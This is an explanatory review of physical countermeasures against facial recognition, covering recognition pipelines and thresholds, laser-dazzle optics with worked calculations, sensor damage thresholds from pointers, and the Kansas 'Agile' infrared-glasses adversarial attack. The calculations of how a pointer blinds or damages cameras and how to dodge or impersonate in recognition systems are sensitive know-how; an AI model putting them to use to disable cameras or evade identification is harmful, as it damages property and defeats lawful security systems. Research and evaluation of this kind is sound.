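# Laser pointers and other physical countermeasures against facial recognition: how they work and how well they transfer between systems

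## How a face-recognition system works and what can go wrong at each step

A facial recognition system records a face with a camera, reduces the picture to a list of numbers, and compares that list with others made from photographs of known people. Phones use this to unlock, border agencies use it to check travellers, and some police forces run it on live street cameras. People who do not want to be identified have tried to defeat these systems with laser pointers, infrared light, projected patterns, printed accessories, make-up and special glasses, and security researchers have tested many of the same methods in laboratories. Researchers call these methods physical attacks, meaning changes made in front of the camera rather than edits to the image file.

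The best-known use of laser pointers against cameras was during the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, where demonstrators aimed them at the lenses. Like anything else a person does in front of a camera, the light can affect a face-recognition system only by entering through the lens. The failure may not appear until several steps later, though, because each step works on the output of the previous one.

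Very little of the original picture is left after those steps. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (Da Hora, 2026), a critical essay on the technology, gives figures for a typical current system. A surveillance frame holds about two million pixel values. The software finds a face in the frame, marks five points on it, then cuts out and straightens a small square of 12,544 pixels. A neural network turns the square into 512 numbers, which the software compares with a stored list of 512 numbers to produce a single score.

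### The lens and the sensor

A lens focuses light onto a sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells that each supply one pixel. The cells collect light for a set period, the exposure time, and the electronics then read out how much each cell received. Dim scenes need a longer exposure than bright ones, and most cameras adjust this automatically.

Each cell in the camera's sensor can register only a limited amount of light. At that limit the cell is saturated, and it outputs its maximum value however much more light arrives, so its pixel carries no detail. If saturated pixels cover someone's eyes, software can't recover the eyes from that frame. Engineers call this loss of part of an image to bright light "dazzle", and it lasts only as long as the light does. A strong light may also make the camera shorten its exposure, which leaves the rest of the picture, including any faces, too dark.

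Cameras can detect some light that people cannot see. *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a study of an infrared laser built into a pair of glasses, gives the usual sensitivity range of a CMOS sensor (the common type) as 400 to 1,000 nanometres, compared with 400 to 700 for the human eye. Near-infrared light between 700 and 1,000 nanometres can therefore brighten a recording without bystanders noticing. In the study's test images, near-infrared light saturated some pixels and raised the red values of others.

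Most daylight cameras have an infrared-cut filter in front of the sensor because infrared light would distort the colours. Many security cameras move the filter aside at night and light the scene with their own infrared lamps. The same infrared source may therefore ruin the picture on one camera and barely affect it on another, or work on a single camera after dark but not at noon, even when the recognition software is the same.

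Many camera sensors have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the image one after another instead of all at once. If a light flickers quickly, some rows collect light while it is on and others while it is off, so the frame shows stripes. The width and position of the stripes depend on how the flicker rate relates to the sensor's row timing, which differs between camera models.

### Detection and alignment

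The software first checks whether the frame contains a face and where it is. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) reports that neural networks such as MTCNN and RetinaFace have largely overtaken the Haar cascade, an older method that searches for simple patterns of light and dark. If the detector finds nothing, the later steps have no input. Some papers call this detection failure denial of service. Bright light can cause it. When Wang and colleagues turned up their laser far enough, the detector found no face because the image was overexposed.

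After detecting a face, the software aligns it. It locates landmarks, usually the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, then rotates and scales the face until these points sit in standard positions. Even when detection succeeds, glare or a painted shape can shift the estimated position of an eye, so that the next network receives a tilted or badly cropped face.

The effect of these preparatory steps is somewhat hard to measure. Kilany and Mahfouz report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, Google's recognition model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removed about two thirds of the errors. *CipherFace* (2025), a paper on encrypted face recognition, cites research that attributes up to 42% of a system's performance to detection and a further 6% to alignment. These shares depend heavily on which detectors and photographs the researchers compared, so the ranking of detection above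 alignment is more informative than the exact figures.

### From a face to a list of numbers

The recognition model, a neural network trained on very large collections of faces, turns the aligned square into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings of the same person's images lie close together, and those of different people lie far apart. Their length ranges from 128 numbers in one version of FaceNet to 4,096 in VGG-Face; ArcFace, a widely used model, commonly produces 512. An embedding has meaning only through its position relative to other embeddings, so no single number stands for a feature such as nose width or eye colour.

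Most systems measure closeness by cosine similarity. If *x* is the embedding of the new image and *y* the embedding on file,

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The formula multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

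As an example with only two numbers per list, suppose the file holds (0.6, 0.8) for a woman named Anna. Every list in this example is a vector of length 1, so the fraction's denominator is 1 and can be ignored.

- A new photograph of Anna gives (0.8, 0.6). The score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, a clear match.
- A stranger gives (0.8, −0.6). The score is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, a clear non-match.
- A third photograph gives (1, 0) and scores 0.6.

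The third photograph might show Anna in bad light or somebody who resembles her, and it is impossible to tell which from the score. The system therefore uses a match threshold, the similarity above which it treats two faces as the same person. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for a surveillance system, sets it at 0.35. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which searches crowds for missing people, sets it at 0.72. Both use ArcFace embeddings and cosine similarity, but the third photograph would count as a match only in *City Sentinel*.

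### What the threshold trades away

Raising the threshold reduces the number of strangers who match, but it also makes the system miss more people it should recognise. Lowering it has the opposite effect, so an operator can't use the threshold to reduce both errors at once.

In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the UK's National Physical Laboratory measured how the match threshold affects errors in the software that searches the Police National Database. The laboratory compared photographs of 401 volunteers with a collection of about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. At a threshold of 0.9, the hit rate fell to 91.9%, but none of the 3,914 searches for people absent from the database returned anyone. At 0.8, false positives occurred in 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 5.5% for Black subjects and 9.9% for Black women.

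At the 0.9 threshold, the software missed about one search in twelve even though nobody was trying to hide. A countermeasure trial that counts misses among people wearing a device therefore has to subtract the misses that would have happened without it. That baseline depends on the threshold and on who takes part.

A threshold chosen for one product can't be carried over to another. NIST, the US standards institute that tests these algorithms, explains in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that some developers score similarity from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000, and that the right threshold often changes between versions of the same algorithm. A similarity score of 0.6 also does not mean a 60% probability of a match. Thresholds vary within British policing too. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives 0.6 as the threshold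 in some live police systems. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the National Physical Laboratory recommends 0.64, that the Home Office has adopted this value, and that police may still use a lower one.

### One face or many

Verification compares a face with one record, as when a phone checks whether the person holding it is its owner. Identification compares a face with every record in a collection to find the most similar, as when a camera checks passers-by against a police watchlist.

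Identification is harder because a stranger has to score low against every person on the list, and each extra name is another chance of a false match. As long as false matches are rare, ten times as many names means about ten times as many false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) uses this rule to estimate false alerts at a threshold of 55 on that product's scale. It gives about one per 5,700 passers-by for a watchlist of 18,000 faces, and one per 57,000 for a watchlist of 1,800. These estimates are uncertain because they were scaled down from results for a list of 180,000 faces, on which only three of the volunteers set off a false alert.

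The hit rate in the same test was 89%, so the live system failed to recognise volunteers about one time in nine as they walked past police cameras. They walked past repeatedly in busy London streets, in sunny weather, some of them in hats and sunglasses. The hit rate ranged from 84% to 93% depending on place and day, a slightly wider spread than the one between demographic groups.

Systems also differ in how they use the score. A boarding gate opens only if the score meets a threshold. A detective searching with a still from a crime scene may apply no threshold. The software then returns a ranked list, which the National Physical Laboratory assumed could run to 200 candidates, and officers judge the faces themselves. A disguise that lowers someone's score from 0.96 to 0.6 might prevent a match at the gate but still leave that person at the top of the detective's list.

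### Three ways to make it fail

Attackers pursue three results, and the names for them vary between papers. A detection failure means the system finds no face. Dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation, means the system finds a face but does not match it to the right person. Impersonation means the system matches the face to another person, either one the attacker chose (targeted) or anyone else enrolled (untargeted).

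When detection fails, often because the sensor recorded too little of the face, the process stops early. Whether this helps someone avoiding recognition depends on the setting. A street camera that finds no face raises no alert. But Wang and colleagues describe venue gates that check visitors against a list of banned people and open only after the system finds a face that is not on it. Blinding the camera would keep such a gate closed, so a banned visitor would need to dodge, which means being detected but not matched to the list.

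In a dodging attack, the system still detects the face but fails to match it to the person's record. The attack has to move the embedding far enough from that record, in almost any direction, for the score to drop below the threshold. In the example above, a change that turned Anna's (0.8, 0.6) into (1, 0) would succeed at a threshold of 0.72 but fail at 0.35. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, therefore means little without the threshold used.

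Impersonation is harder than evasion because the embedding has to be close to another person's record. Untargeted impersonation is easier than targeted because a match with any enrolled person counts, and longer watchlists offer more possible matches, which is also why they produce more false alerts. Success also depends on how close the two faces' embeddings are to begin with. When the Kansas researchers had fifteen volunteers try to pass for five randomly chosen people, two of the five could not be impersonated at any laser setting because no volunteer's face started close enough to theirs.

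Cameras also record continuously, so an impersonator can fail on many frames and needs to succeed on only one. Someone dodging recognition has to avoid it the whole time, because one clear frame may be enough to identify them. A per-image success rate therefore overstates how well dodging works in practice more than it does for impersonation.

### Changes computed against the model

Glare and a scarf over the mouth work by removing information. A different kind of attack leaves the face in plain view and exploits the way the network processes it. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines an adversarial example as an input that stays similar to the original but alters the model's output to the attacker's choice. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, state it as a search for the smallest change δ to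 an image *x* that makes the output of the model *f* different:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

An attacker trying to fool face recognition aims to change the embedding. In a dodging attack, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that lowers the embedding's similarity to the person's own record. In an impersonation attack, the attacker looks for one that raises its similarity to someone else's. *AuraMask* (2026), a project that develops protective filters for photographs, targets only the embedding step, after the software has found and aligned the face.

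A small change to an image can be enough to fool a network. One explanation, which Guesmi and colleagues take from earlier work by Goodfellow, is that small effects add up. A network repeatedly multiplies inputs by weights and sums the products. If the attacker shifts every pixel slightly in the direction determined by its weight, thousands of tiny effects accumulate, whereas random noise of equal strength would mostly cancel out. In a toy classifier that Guesmi and colleagues reproduce, adding or subtracting 0.5 at each input raises the probability of the wrong class from 12% to 82%. They also note that researchers have not agreed on the cause, and some attribute it to gaps in the training data.

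An attacker in front of a camera cannot adjust every pixel of the image. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a physical attack as a patch, in which the attacker's pattern replaces only a marked region of the image, such as a pair of glasses frames or a spot of projected light. A digital attack can spread its changes over the whole image, but a patch covers only a few hundred or thousand pixels, so its changes are usually large and visible. A laser pointer waved at the lens relies on saturating the camera's sensor, whatever recognition model is used, so it requires no calculated pattern.

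Papers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the target system. A white-box attacker knows the whole system and can calculate how changing each pixel would move the embedding. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the system's inner workings, though NIST allows that such an attacker may submit images and see the results. Black-box attackers usually compute the pattern on a surrogate, a model they do have, and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it works unchanged on the target. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge of the system.

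Papers define white-box and grey-box attacks differently. The white-box attacker in the Kansas laser study knows the recognition networks, the list of enrolled faces and the camera's parameters, but has not seen the data used to train the embedding model. NIST's definition of full knowledge includes the training data and does not mention a camera. The Kansas group uses "grey-box" for an attacker who knows who is enrolled but does not know the networks. Guesmi and colleagues use it for any attack prepared on one model and used on another, so grey-box success rates in different papers may measure quite different things.

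## How laser light blinds a camera

A laser pointer blinds a camera by saturating its sensor, so whether a face stays visible depends on how much light gets through the lens and how far that light spreads. *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors* (Ritt, 2019) gives equations for both that non-specialists can use, and compares the results with measurements on two cameras. The equations cover lasers that shine continuously, as most pointers do.

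### How much of the beam enters the lens

A laser beam widens slowly as it travels. If it leaves the laser with diameter $d_0$ and spreads at an angle Φ, in radians, its diameter at distance *z* is

$$d(z) = \sqrt{d_0^2 + \Phi^2 z^2}$$

Beyond a few metres, $d_0$ hardly matters and the beam's width is close to Φ*z*, so doubling the distance doubles the width and spreads the same power over four times the area.

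The beam has no sharp edge. It is brightest in the middle and fades outwards in a bell curve, and *d* is the diameter of the circle that holds 86% of the power. Irradiance means power per unit of area. For a laser of power *P*, the irradiance at the centre of the beam is

$$E = \frac{8P}{\pi d^2}$$

Only light that falls on the lens opening can reach the sensor. For an opening of diameter *a* at the centre of the beam, the power that enters is

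$$P_{in} = P\left(1 - e^{-2a^2/d^2}\right)$$

A lens wider than the beam takes in most of the power. From far away, the beam is usually much wider than the lens, so most of the light lands on the camera's housing or the wall behind it. Ritt extended the equations to short range because people at demonstrations use powerful pointers close up.

### How the light spreads over the sensor

The lens focuses the beam to a point, at the place in the picture where the laser itself appears. If the focus were perfect, the laser would saturate only a few pixels. But light bends at the edge of the lens opening, an effect called diffraction, and this surrounds the bright point with faint rings. The rings lie closer together than the pixels of most sensors, so the camera records a smooth glow instead. When the beam is much wider than the lens, the mean irradiance of this glow at a distance *r* from the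 centre is

$$E(r) = \frac{P_{in}\,T\,\lambda\,F}{\pi^3 r^3}$$

Here *T* is the share of light the lens lets through, λ is the wavelength, and *F* is the f-number (the focal length divided by the width of the opening).

Because of the $r^3$, the glow is eight times weaker at twice the distance from the centre. Pixels saturate out to the radius at which the glow has dropped to the saturation level $E_{sat}$. Setting $E(r)$ equal to $E_{sat}$ and solving for the radius gives

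$$r_{sat} = \left(\frac{P_{in}\,T\,\lambda\,F}{\pi^3 E_{sat}}\right)^{1/3}$$

The width of the blinded spot therefore grows as the cube root of the power. Doubling the width takes eight times the power, and making the spot ten times as wide takes a thousand times the power.

Benoist and Schleijpen (2014), in *Modeling of the over-exposed pixel area of CCD cameras*, found this cube-root growth when they shone a green laser into cameras with CCD sensors, an older type than CMOS. Researchers had already seen it in infrared cameras. The rule also holds fairly well for CMOS sensors. If the diameter grows as the cube root of the power, the area should grow as the power raised to 0.67, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fresnel Diffraction Model for Laser Dazzling Spots*, calculated an exponent of 0.64. Their experiment with one common type of CMOS chip agreed with the simulation to within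 3%.

At higher power the spots grew faster than the cube root predicts. Benoist and Schleijpen attribute this to scattered light, which bounces off tiny imperfections in the glass and lands far from the focus. Ritt's measurements of an Allied Vision industrial camera under blue laser light show the same change. Raising the irradiance at the lens eightfold, from 3.75 to 29.8 microwatts per square centimetre (µW/cm²), slightly less than doubled the spot's radius, from 64 to 121 pixels. A further fivefold increase more than doubled it, to 298 pixels.

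Scatter also makes results from one camera hard to apply to another. Ritt measured seven lenses and found that the parameter describing the strength of the scatter varied ninetyfold between them. Using all the measured scatter values, Ritt's formula gives a spot more than three times as wide for the worst lens as for the best under the same bright beam. A higher price did not ensure less scatter, since the lens that scattered least cost about €170 and the one that scattered most cost about €500.

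These figures are for clean glass. In October 2018 a NATO research group tested cameras on a cable car in the German Alps, some of them behind a used aircraft canopy. *NATO SET-249 joint measurement campaign on laser dazzle effects in airborne scenarios* (Eberle, Kinerk and colleagues, 2019) reports that the canopy changed the dazzle pattern substantially. A scratched or dusty dome over a security camera would probably do the same.

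### What automatic exposure does

The saturation level depends on the camera's settings as well as its sensor. Ritt estimates it as

$$E_{sat} \approx 0.5 \cdot \frac{C\,hc/\lambda}{\eta\,A\,t}$$

*C* is the number of electrons a pixel can hold, *hc*/λ is the energy of one photon, η is the share of photons that the pixel turns into electrons, *A* is the pixel's area and *t* is the exposure time. Automatic exposure usually keeps the average pixel about half full with light from the scene, so the laser only has to fill the other half, which gives the factor of 0.5.

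With a longer exposure, less intense light is enough to saturate the sensor, so a camera that lengthens its exposure after dark is easier to dazzle at night than at noon. At an exposure of 8.3 milliseconds, Ritt's two cameras saturated when the light reaching the sensor was roughly 1 and 5 µW/cm².

If the glare makes a camera cut its exposure to an eighth, the saturation level rises eightfold. By the cube-root rule, the spot shrinks to half its width, but the rest of the picture becomes an eighth as bright. How much a camera cuts its exposure depends on which parts of the picture it uses to measure brightness. Ritt's spot measurements do not include this effect, because the exposure stayed the same at every laser power.

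### A 5 mW pointer at 15 metres

Five milliwatts (mW) is the US limit for products sold as laser pointers. Suppose the beam of such a pointer is 1.5 mm wide when it leaves the device and widens by 1 mm per metre, so that Φ is 0.001. These are round figures for illustration. At 15 m the diameter is

$$d = \sqrt{1.5^2 + 15^2} \approx 15\ \text{mm}$$

and the irradiance at the centre of the beam is

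$$E = \frac{8 \times 5\ \text{mW}}{\pi \times (1.5\ \text{cm})^2} \approx 5.6\ \text{mW/cm}^2$$

That is 5,600 µW/cm². Eberle and colleagues found dazzle effective at "a few μW/cm²", so this ordinary pointer delivers over a thousand times the irradiance needed. That margin allows for poor assumptions. If the beam widened three times as fast, the irradiance would still be about 600 µW/cm². With the original beam, it would drop to 5 µW/cm² only at about 500 m.

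Only a little of the light has to enter the lens to blind the camera. A lens with a 2 mm opening lets in 3.5% of the beam, or about 0.17 mW, according to the formula for $P_{in}$.

### When the blinded area covers a face

"Effective" does not mean that the whole picture turns white. *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors* includes measurements for both of Ritt's cameras under blue laser light, with the width of the spot given as a share of the picture's width:

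| Irradiance at the lens (µW/cm²) | VRmagic camera | Allied Vision camera |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.05 | 2% | 2% |
| about 4 | 19% | 9% |
| about 15 | 40% | 13% |
| about 30 | 62% | 17% |
| about 370 | spot runs past the picture's edge | 65% |

At about 4 µW/cm², near the level in the NATO trial, these spots would hide a circle 26 to 37 cm wide, roughly the size of a head, around a laser 15 m away. Because the circle is centred on the laser, a pointer held next to an ear would hide the holder's face, but one held at waist height would not.

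The 5 mW pointer in the example is far brighter than anything in the table and would probably white out the whole picture on both cameras. But both cameras had narrow views, about 7° and 11° wide. A security camera in a lobby or square may take in 90°. For a small lens with an f-number of 2, and sensors that saturate at the same levels as Ritt's, the scatter formula gives a spot between 16° and 30° across.

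If a friend stands 3 m to one side of the person with the pointer, and both are about 15 m from the camera, the friend appears 11° away from the laser in the picture. A 30° spot reaches 15° from the laser and covers the friend's face, while a 16° spot reaches only 8° and misses it. The spot sizes are rough, because Ritt did not test wide-angle lenses and the largest measured spots were somewhat wider than the formula predicted.

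So laser power doesn't limit a person who wants to hide only their own face, but it matters for hiding a group from a wide-angle camera, because the spot has to reach people standing well away from the laser.

### Why aim is the harder part

The beam in the example is bright but only about 15 mm wide when it reaches the camera. Its irradiance follows a bell curve, falling below 5 µW/cm² about 14 mm from the centre. If the centre of the beam misses the lens by more than that, the dazzle largely stops. At 15 m, this corresponds to an aiming error of about a twentieth of a degree.

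A pointer ten times as strong, with the same beam shape, would widen the aiming margin only from 14 to 16 mm. A beam that spreads faster is easier to keep on the lens, and the pointer in this example has so much spare power that the beam would still be bright enough. Real pointers may also leak some light outside the main beam, which would make the margin slightly larger than calculated.

IPVM, a research group that tests surveillance equipment, had the same problem when it aimed lasers at three types of security camera in 2019. *If your camera is hit by a laser beam*, a guide on a laser-safety website, quotes the group's video. The testers could easily blind a camera for a moment, but they found it very difficult to keep a hand-held laser on target from about 5 feet (1.5 m) or more away. To blind a camera consistently from about 50 feet (15 m), they had to clamp the laser to a fixed object.

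Brief misses matter because one clear frame may be enough for a match. If a hand-held beam stayed on the lens 90% of the time, which would be very good aim, a camera taking 25 frames a second would still record two or three undazzled frames every second. Those frames may be dark if the exposure has not yet recovered. A narrow beam also reaches only one camera at a time, so it does not affect a second camera across the street.

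The claim that aim, not power, limits a laser pointer therefore holds up well for one person and one camera at ordinary distances. Careful measurements support the optics, but the evidence on how steadily people can aim comes from one informal test by IPVM, which published no figures for how long the beam stayed on the lens.

### Tests with recognition software

Most dazzle researchers measure damage to the picture without examining how that damage would affect software. Benoist and Schleijpen modelled the number of overexposed pixels. Ritt counted the overexposed pixels in pictures from an earlier experiment, then calculated the size of a disc with the same area. In that experiment, Ritt, Schwarz and Eberle had pointed cameras at a chart of dark and bright squares and measured how much image information was lost as the laser grew stronger.

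In papers from 2007 and 2009, a French-led group, Durécu and colleagues, measured the dazzling of television and CCD cameras by how well pattern-recognition algorithms still performed. Those algorithms predate the neural networks in today's face-recognition systems by several years, so the results are weak evidence of how a current system would perform.

*Invisible CMOS Camera Dazzling for Conducting Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes clear dazzle on a laptop camera from a flickering laser with an average power of 5 mW and a beam about 3.5 mm wide. It gives the minimum average irradiance for dazzle as 50 mW/cm², thousands of times the level in the NATO trial. This figure seems to describe one set-up rather than a general minimum, because it is almost exactly what the paper's own beam delivers, and Ritt's VRmagic camera lost 62% of its picture width at less than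 a thousandth of that irradiance. The paper is about neural networks in general, not face recognition.

None of these studies ran a modern face-recognition system on pictures from a camera dazzled by a pointer. The nearest result is from the infrared laser glasses described earlier, which at high power overexposed the image until the detector found no face. A spot that covers the whole face would probably have the same effect. The outcome is less certain when glare covers one eye or automatic exposure leaves the face in deep shadow. The detector might miss the face, or the recognition model might still produce an embedding close enough to match. Nobody can give a success rate for pointer dazzle against face recognition without tests that report the match threshold and the share of frames affected.

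### Permanent damage

Dazzle ends when the laser light stops reaching the camera. Permanent damage takes far more light, because the focused beam has to heat part of the sensor enough to destroy it. One of Ritt's cameras saturated at about 1 µW/cm² on the sensor, while damage to the same model of chip began at about 73,000 W/cm², about 70 billion times higher. Damage would come before saturation only if the exposure were shorter than a tenth of a trillionth of a second, and ordinary cameras use exposures from a few millionths of a second to several hundredths of a second.

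The damage figure comes from Schwarz and colleagues, who published their measurements in the journal *Optical Engineering* in 2017. They focused a continuous green laser through an 80 mm lens onto a spot about 26 micrometres wide and exposed each test site on the sensor once, for between a quarter of a second and ten seconds. The irradiance at which damage began, in thousands of watts per square centimetre, was:

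| Sensor | 0.25 s | 1 s | 5 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMOS, monochrome | 75 | 73 | 56 | 48 |
| CMOS, colour | 57 | – | – | – |
| CCD, monochrome | 146 | 118 | 93 | 95 |
| CCD, colour | 14 | 13 | 11 | 8.1 |

Increasing the exposure time fortyfold lowered the monochrome CMOS sensor's damage threshold by only about a third. Peak brightness therefore matters much more than how long the laser stays on, and a strong enough beam can damage a sensor in a quarter of a second. The colour CCD failed at about a tenth of the level of the monochrome CCD. These results cover one CMOS and one CCD chip family, but Ritt expects the thresholds of other sensors to fall in the same general range, between 10,000 and 100,000 W/cm².

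IPVM tested whether lasers damage complete cameras, and the industry blog Image Sensors World reprinted its summary. At about 50 feet or farther, no laser caused permanent damage. At 5 to 10 feet, even small pointers below 5 mW destroyed a few pixels at a time. Lasers labelled 30,000 mW destroyed larger groups of pixels and made a camera smoke within seconds of steady aiming.

A commenter on the blog objected that IPVM had taken the power from the labels and had not measured it, the beam's width or the effect of wavelength. The commenter argued that a real 30 W laser would be far too big for a hand-held pointer and would destroy a sensor instantly. IPVM conceded that it had not measured the output but stood by the damage shown in its video. The safety guide, *If your camera is hit by a laser beam*, calls 30 W extremely unlikely and suggests about 3 W.

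Labels on small pointers are unreliable too. When NIST researchers tested three green pointers advertised at 10 mW, one gave off only dim green light but nearly 20 mW of invisible infrared. Some of IPVM's "5 mW" pointers may therefore have been stronger than they looked.

Even so, the optics make the result for small pointers plausible. For the same 5 mW pointer and an ideal lens with a 2 mm opening and an f-number of 2, Ritt's formula gives about 225,000 W/cm² at the centre of the focused spot from 2 m away, which is above every threshold in the table. From 15 m it gives about 11,000 W/cm², which would put only the colour CCD at risk. A real lens focuses less sharply, and heat escapes faster from such a tiny spot than from the one Schwarz and colleagues used, so the true risk is lower at both distances.

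IPVM's result for the strong lasers is harder to explain. At 3 W, the same calculation predicts damage from well beyond 50 feet. Ritt estimated that, in a worst case, a half-watt laboratory laser could damage a CMOS camera with an 80 mm lens from 276 m away. The beams in IPVM's test may have spread much faster, or may not have stayed on the lens long enough to cause damage. Nobody measured the beams, so the test does not establish that 50 feet is a safe distance.

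In its later article *Why you should never point a laser pointer at a security camera*, Engadget wrongly reports that IPVM could not cause permanent damage at roughly 5 feet, whatever the strength of the laser. According to IPVM's own summary, the lasers did no damage at about 50 feet, but even the weakest pointers destroyed pixels at 5 to 10 feet. The testers began to find aiming difficult at 5 feet. Engadget also states that a laser below 5 mW is unlikely to cause more than temporary glare, which conflicts with IPVM's finding about the weakest pointers.

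Damage of this kind does little to hide a face, because a few dead pixels out of two million are unlikely to affect recognition. However, *If your camera is hit by a laser beam* notes that one damaged point can sometimes knock out a whole row or column. Engadget reports that a man in Clearwater, Florida, was arrested in 2021 for aiming a laser at surveillance cameras owned by the Church of Scientology. He left dead spots and caused more than $2,000 of damage, but the cameras still recorded him.

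## Laser light that changes the recorded face

A laser can defeat facial recognition with much less light than it takes to blind the camera. The camera still records the face and the detector still finds it, but the face looks different. If the difference moves the embedding far enough, the system matches the face to the wrong person or to nobody. Wang and colleagues at the University of Kansas ran the main test of this idea on faces, using infrared laser glasses they built, and named the attack Agile.

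### Rings on the picture

A small laser diode in the glasses shines into the camera in front of the wearer. In the recorded picture, the light appears as a bright dot surrounded by rings, and the face behind it looks blurred and too red.

The rings are an interference pattern, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the laser's very narrow spectrum and the several lenses inside a camera. Some of the light bounces between lens surfaces before it reaches the sensor, so it travels slightly further than the rest. The two sets of waves produce bright rings where they arrive in step and dark rings where they arrive out of step and cancel. An ordinary lamp emits many wavelengths, whose rings would overlap and wash out. The pattern therefore depends on the camera's lenses as well as on the laser.

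As the laser's power rises, the blurred area grows. Even a small change to the recorded face can make the system mistake the wearer for someone else. Stronger light hides features that the recognition model relies on, so the wearer no longer matches their own record. Near the top of the laser's power range, the system fails to detect a face. The power needed for each effect varies from person to person, so a setting that lets one wearer avoid recognition may cause impersonation or a detection failure for another.

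A few symbols show why the attack is hard to control. Let *x* be the picture of the face, $L_p$ the light pattern at power *p*, and *f* the recognition model. The embedding of the altered face is then

$$e(p) = f(x + L_p)$$

The attacker mainly adjusts the laser's power, *p*, whereas a printed pattern has thousands of pixels to choose. Increasing *p* moves the embedding along a single path through a space of hundreds of dimensions. That path may pass near somebody's record, but the attacker can't choose whose.

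### Results without tuning

Wang and colleagues first tried every power setting in turn. Five people, chosen at random from fifteen volunteers, tried to stop FaceNet from recognising them. On average, only 18 of 190 settings (9.4%) worked, and these lay in a narrow band.

Someone who tries settings one by one in front of a live camera would therefore probably be recognised before finding one that works. Being recognised as somebody else also counted as a success in this test, but it would not help at a gate that checks for banned visitors if the other person was banned too.

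Targeted impersonation was much harder. The five targets, two of whom none of the volunteers could impersonate, came from LFW, a public collection of face photographs. Fifteen volunteers with 190 settings each made 2,850 attempts per target:

| Target | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 22 | 0.77% |
| 3 | 17 | 0.60% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

The paper lists a 2.1% success rate for the fourth target, but 6 successes in 2,850 attempts is 0.21%, and its text gives 0.77% as the highest rate. Across all five targets, about one attempt in 317 succeeded.

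Impersonating someone was much easier when any person in the database would do. In physical tests, all fifteen volunteers matched at least one of the 1,000 people in the database. The system used MTCNN to find faces and DeepFace, a recognition model from Facebook, to compare them. In a simulation with fifteen laser settings, the volunteers' faces matched 722, 181 or 370 of the 1,000 people, depending on which of three formulas the system used to measure the distance between embeddings.

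It is hard to tell how much of this the laser caused, because Wang and colleagues give no laser-off count alongside these figures. Fifteen faces at fifteen settings, each compared with 1,000 people, give 225,000 chances of a match, and some matches might have happened with the laser off. The fourfold spread between the three formulas also suggests that the result depends as much on DeepFace's thresholds as on the laser.

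### Narrowing the search with simulated faces

Agile's main contribution is a way to avoid most of the failed attempts. Before going near the camera, the attacker simulates the attack on a computer:

1. A model of the laser and lenses predicts the ring pattern at each power.
2. Software adds these patterns to photographs of possible attackers.
3. The recognition model turns the altered photographs into embeddings and compares them with the records in the face database.
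4. The attacker takes the most promising settings to the real camera.

Simulating every combination of attacker, target and setting would take a lot of computing, so two filters first discard attacker-target pairs that seem unlikely to be mistaken for each other once the laser has altered the attacker's face. One keeps pairs whose face embeddings are already similar. The other, called Point-Specific Activation Similarity, uses a technique that shows which parts of a picture influence a face comparison.

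Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that searching only the promising range can raise the success rate to, for example, 80% within 8 seconds. They also report that the settings and targets the simulation picked agreed closely with the results of real attacks. The untuned impersonation attempts took 283.5 seconds on average. If that time covers all 190 settings, each took about 1.5 seconds, so 8 seconds allows only five or six tries. Reaching 80% in so few tries would mean that the simulation predicts the real camera's picture very well.

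The 80% isn't directly comparable to the 0.77%, though. The untuned trials used randomly chosen targets and counted every setting. The tuned impersonation attack also recommends attackers, which removes hopeless attacker-target pairs before testing, such as anyone paired with the first or fifth target above. Part of any improvement therefore comes from choosing easier cases. The introduction also doesn't specify which kind of attack or recognition model the 80% refers to, or whether success means fooling the system for a single frame or the full 8 seconds, a distinction that matters most for dodging.

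Wang's doctoral dissertation, *Toward Practical and Stealthy Sensor Exploitation*, includes the laser attack and describes "consistently high success rates across diverse conditions". Its abstract gives no figures to support this.

### Where the glasses could work

Wang and colleagues assume that the wearer stands at a steady distance of 20 to 60 cm from the camera, with the laser pointing directly at the lens. They say this is the distance at which a full-HD camera can detect a face, which they define as a face at least 112 pixels wide. By simple geometry, however, a full-HD webcam with a 60° view should still record a face at that width from about 2 m away. The assumed distance suits a gate or a login screen, but not a street camera several metres overhead.

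Even at close range, the wearer has to keep fairly still. At 40 cm, turning the head by one degree moves the beam about 7 mm, which could be enough for a narrow beam to miss a small lens. Wang and colleagues say that the wearer can use ghost images, the faint reflections that a bright light leaves elsewhere in a picture, to aim the laser, and can adjust its power to correct for small errors in distance.

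The strongest version of the attack is also white-box, meaning the attacker needs to know the internal details of the recognition model. An outsider at an airport gate would not have that information, but an employee who helped install a door-entry system might.

Agile can use either of two lasers, with wavelengths of 685 and 785 nanometres. The 685-nanometre light falls just inside the visible range given in the paper, so people can see it as a dim, deep red. The untuned dodging trials used the 785-nanometre laser, which falls outside that range. Bystanders are less likely to notice this laser, but a typical daylight camera is more likely to block it, because an infrared-cut filter would probably block much more of the light at 785 nanometres than at 685.

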